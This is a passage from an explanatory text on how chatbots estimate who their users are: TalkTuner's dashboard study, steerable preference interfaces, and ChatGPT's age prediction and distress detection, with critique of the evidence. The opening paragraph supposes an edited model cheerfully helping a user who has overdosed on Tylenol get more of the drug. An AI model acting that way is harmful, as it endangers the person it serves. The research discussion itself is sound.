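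Editing could also show which internal patterns regulate the warmth of a reply. In the case of the cheerful user who had taken too much Tylenol, researchers could remove the "terrified" pattern. If the reply then matched the user's good mood and helped them get more of the drug, that would suggest that the model's representation of danger normally limits its warmth.

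## User models in use: dashboards and distress detection

In the editing experiments, researchers changed a model's estimate of the user, and a classifier or another language model usually scored the reply. If the software showed users the estimate, they could change it and judge the reply themselves. They know their own age and income, and they are the ones the advice affects.

In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) propose a dashboard that would show a chatbot's model of the user and its model of itself, such as whether it is writing fact or fiction. They argue that a chatbot needs a dashboard for the same reason that a car needs a fuel gauge. The closest precedent they cite is the touchscreen in a Tesla, which shows the driver the cars and lanes that the software has detected.

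Portuguese speakers can already see part of the user model, because Portuguese usually requires speakers to choose a gender for the person they address. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms while helping a woman choose clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned wearing a dress. She would not have had this clue in English. Viégas and Wattenberg concede that a program using only word statistics might switch in the same way, and they presented the whole proposal as untested.

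"The System Model and the User Model" suggests that a dashboard could be useful even when it is wrong. At a stop light, a Tesla's display sometimes shows nearby cars jumping between lanes, which reminds the driver that the software is fallible. Similarly, a display that wavered between "adult" and "child" could prompt the user to clarify their age. The paper is more cautious about estimates that might hurt users. A programmer could feel insulted by a low estimate of their skill, so the paper suggests asking whether a reading is true, necessary and kind before showing it. For example, "Distressed: 90%" might be true but unkind to show to someone who has just lost a job.

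### What a TalkTuner user sees

Viégas and Wattenberg also helped Chen and colleagues build a working version, TalkTuner, on LLaMa2Chat-13B. The team didn't simply have the chatbot state its assumptions because, when asked for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. In one example, the middle layers had the right answer, but the last two layers replaced it with a refusal. A dashboard can therefore show an estimate that the chatbot won't state.

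TalkTuner has a dashboard to the left of an ordinary chat window. The dashboard shows the most likely category for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%. All four start as "unknown" and change as the conversation goes on.

Hovering over a confidence bar brings up two arrows, the right one to pin the attribute at 100% and the left one to pin it at 0%. When a user pins "male", a "Pinned" label appears, the chatbot rewrites its answer, and an alert marks the change. Pinning uses the steering that changed the answers in Chen and colleagues' earlier tests.

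The dashboard's readings come from the reading probes, but pinning an attribute steers the model along a control probe. A bar at 100% after pinning therefore shows the value the user set, and only the model's new answer can show whether the steering had any effect.

### Nineteen people and a dashboard

Chen and colleagues then recruited 19 people for a within-subject study, in which every participant used three versions of the interface: a plain chatbot, one with a dashboard they could only read, and one with a dashboard they could also control. With each version they did one task, getting advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, an itinerary for a dream vacation or a personal exercise plan. They thought aloud as they worked, filled in questionnaires after the first and third versions, and gave an interview at the end.

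The researchers randomized the tasks but don't report randomizing the order of the interfaces. If everyone used the plain chatbot first and the full dashboard last, practice or novelty may account for some of the difference in ratings.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Participants did not report their socioeconomic status, so the accuracy of that reading is unknown. Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate.

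The 78% accuracy is less impressive given who took part. All 19 participants had a college degree or more, and 17 were between 18 and 34. A display that always showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would have averaged between 82% and 86%, because it would have been right about age for at least 17 people, education for all 19 and gender for the 11 women. The study therefore could not show that the age and education readings adapt to real users. It did show that the readings can be wrong. The display labeled two women, one who asked for camping ideas and another who said she owned no dresses, as men with only some schooling.

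Averaged over all turns, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Accuracy rose steadily over the conversation for men but hardly improved for women. Chen and colleagues caution that the gap may not be statistically significant in so small a sample. The individual errors suggest stereotyping, though, as a third woman was read as male after saying she enjoyed outdoor activities.

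A dashboard can be wrong about the user and still accurately show what the chatbot assumes. One man received suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed "female", and the researchers saw similar matches several times. These users could see why the advice was off, which they could not have learned from a probe's accuracy score. But the match is only a correlation, since the man's words could have produced both the reading and the suggestions.

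### What participants did with the controls

On a 1-to-7 scale, participants rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. They were significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the dashboard than without it. Five participants compared the controls favorably with typing their details into a prompt.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by pinning different values for user attributes and comparing the results. One man had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status toward "low", the chatbot planned an eight-day trip instead. Three women found that the chatbot gave longer and more detailed answers when they pinned "male". One of them said it felt like "an extra filter" that might be keeping information from her.

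Her complaint bears more directly on whether users benefit than anything in the editing experiments. She kept her request the same, changed only the chatbot's estimate of her, and preferred the answer based on the false estimate. The accurate estimate had made the reply worse for her, which GPT-4 could not have shown by judging which reply suits a woman.

Still, each participant compared only a few answers, and nobody pinned a meaningless attribute as a control, so the shortened Maldives trip could be a side effect of steering. The gender comparisons are somewhat better evidence because they compare steering in opposite directions.

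The dashboard's effect on trust was mixed. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its model of them, but people who found stereotyped answers often trusted it less. That loss of trust may be healthy, but it is a problem if seeing their correct age and gender on the display persuades someone to trust an exercise plan that is no better as a result.

Five participants said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and six found the display uncomfortable at times, especially when it was wrong. Seven worried about privacy, including whether advertisers might use the information. One said that a person with little money might not enjoy having to click "low" to get suitable advice. But one woman said that if the chatbot was going to have a model of her anyway, she would rather be able to see and adjust it.

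Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, most had a background in science or technology, and all had used chatbots before. None of the tasks involved distress, and the dashboard did not display it. The study suggests that educated young people like being able to correct a chatbot about their age and gender, but it gives little idea of how a frightened person would use such a control.

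### Setting preferences instead of identity

People may find it easier to correct a chatbot's assumptions about their preferences than its assumptions about who they are. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) let users adjust a model's internal directions for preferences, such as budget versus luxury. Their motivating example is a woman on a low income who writes "I want to treat myself!" without mentioning her finances and gets suggestions for Michelin-starred restaurants.

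They built three interfaces on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, all of which steer the model along a preference direction:

- In SELECT, the user moves a slider between −100 (budget, for example) and 100 (luxury), and can move it again at any time.
- In CALIBRATE, the user compares two replies before the chat begins, one steered to −100 and the other to 100. The setting for the less preferred reply moves halfway toward the other, and the user compares again. After two or three rounds, the software averages the two settings.
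- In LEARN, the user just chats, and the software adjusts the setting according to how dissatisfied each message sounds.

If a CALIBRATE user slightly prefers the luxury reply, the setting for the budget reply moves from −100 to 0. If they then slightly prefer the reply at 0, the setting for the luxury reply moves from 100 to 50, and the final setting is 25. Two rounds like this can only end at −75, −25, 25 or 75, so the method is quick but coarse.

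LEARN updates its setting after each message by the rule

new setting = old setting + p(dissatisfaction × direction)

where direction is positive or negative depending on which way the user seems to want to go, and p rescales the result to suit the model. Dissatisfaction comes from a separate classifier that sorts messages into negative, neutral and positive:

dissatisfaction = 0.75 × P(negative) + 0.25 × P(neutral)

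A weakness of the formula is that a plainly neutral question, such as "Do they open on Sundays?", has a dissatisfaction of 0.25, so it moves the setting even though the user has expressed no preference.

Fourteen people rated their own preferences, tried an unsteered chatbot called PROMPT, and then used the three interfaces in random order. Their tasks were choosing jewelry for a friend, planning a trip to Paris, finding a restaurant and picking recipes. To measure how strongly each reply expressed a preference, Bo and colleagues compared it with Yelp reviews, for example of cheap and expensive places.

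| Interface | Correlation between stated preference and replies | Setting on the correct side | Average error of the setting (points on the −100 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | 0.03 | no setting | no setting |
| SELECT | 0.46 | 86% | 27.8 |
| CALIBRATE | 0.59 | 86% | 41.4 |
| LEARN | 0.14 | 57% | 50.1 |

LEARN put the setting on the correct side for about 8 of the 14 people, barely better than chance. SELECT did much better but still made errors, even though users chose the value themselves. Many users changed their minds during the task.

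CALIBRATE's replies matched people's stated preferences best, but the strength of its steering was unrelated to what the replies expressed (r = 0.04). The steering is therefore very unlikely to explain the match, which may have come from what people typed. One man's calibration ended at −75, on the budget side, but he then asked for diamond studs and designer options. The correlations also treat every message as a separate observation, although each person sent several, so they are less certain than their p-values make them appear.

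Only CALIBRATE was rated clearly higher than PROMPT, on satisfaction and on whether users expected the chatbot to remember their preferences. Bo and colleagues also compared PROMPT with each person's favorite steerable interface, and the favorite scored higher on every question. That comparison favors steering, because the highest of three ratings will usually exceed a single rating even when all four chatbots are equally good.

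The interviews support Chen and colleagues' finding that users want to correct a chatbot's inferences about them. One participant said that if a chatbot made a false inference about her, she would want to "stop that in its tracks". Another felt judged when LEARN displayed a preference she did not have.

A person's preference may not be good for them, even when the model represents it accurately. For the woman who wants to treat herself, a setting she made on a calm day could keep the suggestions affordable when she feels reckless. One participant complained that CALIBRATE's settings felt locked, but being locked in would help here. With SELECT, the woman could move the slider to luxury whenever she wanted.

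### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Chatbots with millions of users also estimate who they are talking to, though not necessarily by looking inside the model. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT uses a separate model to estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. That model uses signals such as the age of the account, the times of day the person is active, how their use changes over time and the age they have given. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the person talks about.

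Among the signals OpenAI lists, topics come from the text of conversations, while account age and hours of use come from records outside them. OpenAI does not mention reading ChatGPT's activations, and none of the listed signals would require it.

If the system predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to content including graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges and romantic role play. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when unsure of someone's age. Adults wrongly flagged as minors can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. After that, OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on the account.

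The help page says the system is "not perfect" but gives no error rate. The only figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had at times classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week, the system would treat about 12 million of them as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* takes the figure from the same newspaper report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

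Age detection also sometimes mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whose accounts ended up with teen restrictions and who felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. There is no published rate for this error. Without it, we can't tell how good the detector is, since it could miss fewer minors by classifying more people as minors.

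### Detecting distress

OpenAI also lets parents get a notification if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress in their teenager. The company's announcement of age prediction mentions this briefly, but does not describe what information the detector uses or how often it is wrong.

This response differs from everything else in the evidence so far because the help comes from a person outside the conversation. ChatGPT's reply to the teenager could stay the same. The teenager might strongly object to the notification and still benefit from it, or a parent might be the cause of the distress.

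False alarms matter more for distress than for age because acute distress is rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 shows it, and that a detector catches 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are invented. The share of alarms that are correct is then

(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

so about eleven in twelve alarms would be false. If the detector only made the reply gentler, this would do little harm. Eleven unnecessary messages to worried parents for every necessary one would be a different matter, and parents might start to ignore them.

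### When the protection comes from outside the model

An outside detector can make an assistant's behavior depend on the user even if the model's own user representation plays no part. Suppose that a company attaches a text classifier to its chatbot, and that whenever the classifier flags distress, the software adds an instruction to warn firmly against risky purchases. A researcher sends the redundancy message from a distressed user and a calm one, and scores the warnings from 0 to 10:

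| | Distressed user | Calm user |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on | 8 | 4 |
| Classifier off | 5 | 4 |

With the classifier on, distress adds 4 points to the warning. The model alone accounts for 1 of them. Someone who could test only the finished product would see a well-judged response to distress and might attribute it to the model.

The company could separate the model's own behavior from the classifier's effect by switching the classifier off. Outside researchers could compare the product with the same model run on its own, but only if the company releases the weights or offers access without the extra software.

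The model's own representation of the user may still be involved when the classifier is on. The model reads an added instruction such as "this user may be in distress", which could change that representation and, through it, the reply. But the estimate would have started with the classifier. This is even clearer in LEARN, where a small classifier judges the user's message and the software then adjusts the model's activations accordingly. The activations change with the user's mood, although nobody has shown that the model estimated it.

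The same would apply if the detector used the model's activations. A company could attach a probe for distress to the model and send a notification whenever the probe fired, while the model wrote the same reply whether or not the user was distressed.

### The mistakes that users correct

User correction works best for errors that users notice and dislike. An adult wrongly given teen restrictions has a reason to send Persona a selfie to prove their age, but a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no complaint and may be pleased. Users are therefore less likely to report the second error, which is the more dangerous one.

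This may explain why TalkTuner and ChatGPT treat corrections differently. TalkTuner accepts whatever the user sets, which suits people who want better travel advice. OpenAI asks for evidence of age, because a teenager who wanted the adult version would otherwise just claim to be an adult. Adults give up some privacy by providing this evidence.

Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *Dashboards for AI*, suggest that dashboards with controls may be especially important for keeping children and other vulnerable users safe. Whether the controls protect these users depends on who can change them. The paper compares dashboards to the artificial horizon and altimeter, which made flying safer in the early 20th century, but unlike a pilot reading an altimeter, a user may not want the dashboard to be accurate. Someone who has just lost a job and hopes to hear that the coin is a good idea might fix "distressed"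 at 0% and find that the chatbot warns them less, which would suit their wishes but probably be bad for them.

A correction is therefore better evidence of benefit when the user had nothing to gain from a false one. The woman who got more detailed answers by pinning "male" meets this condition, since she was trying to find out what the chatbot had withheld and could judge the added detail for herself. For the person with the redundancy pay, researchers would need to look beyond the conversation. They could randomly give some users a dashboard with a distress control and others none. Three months later, a financial adviser who doesn't know which group each person was in could assess what they had done with the money.
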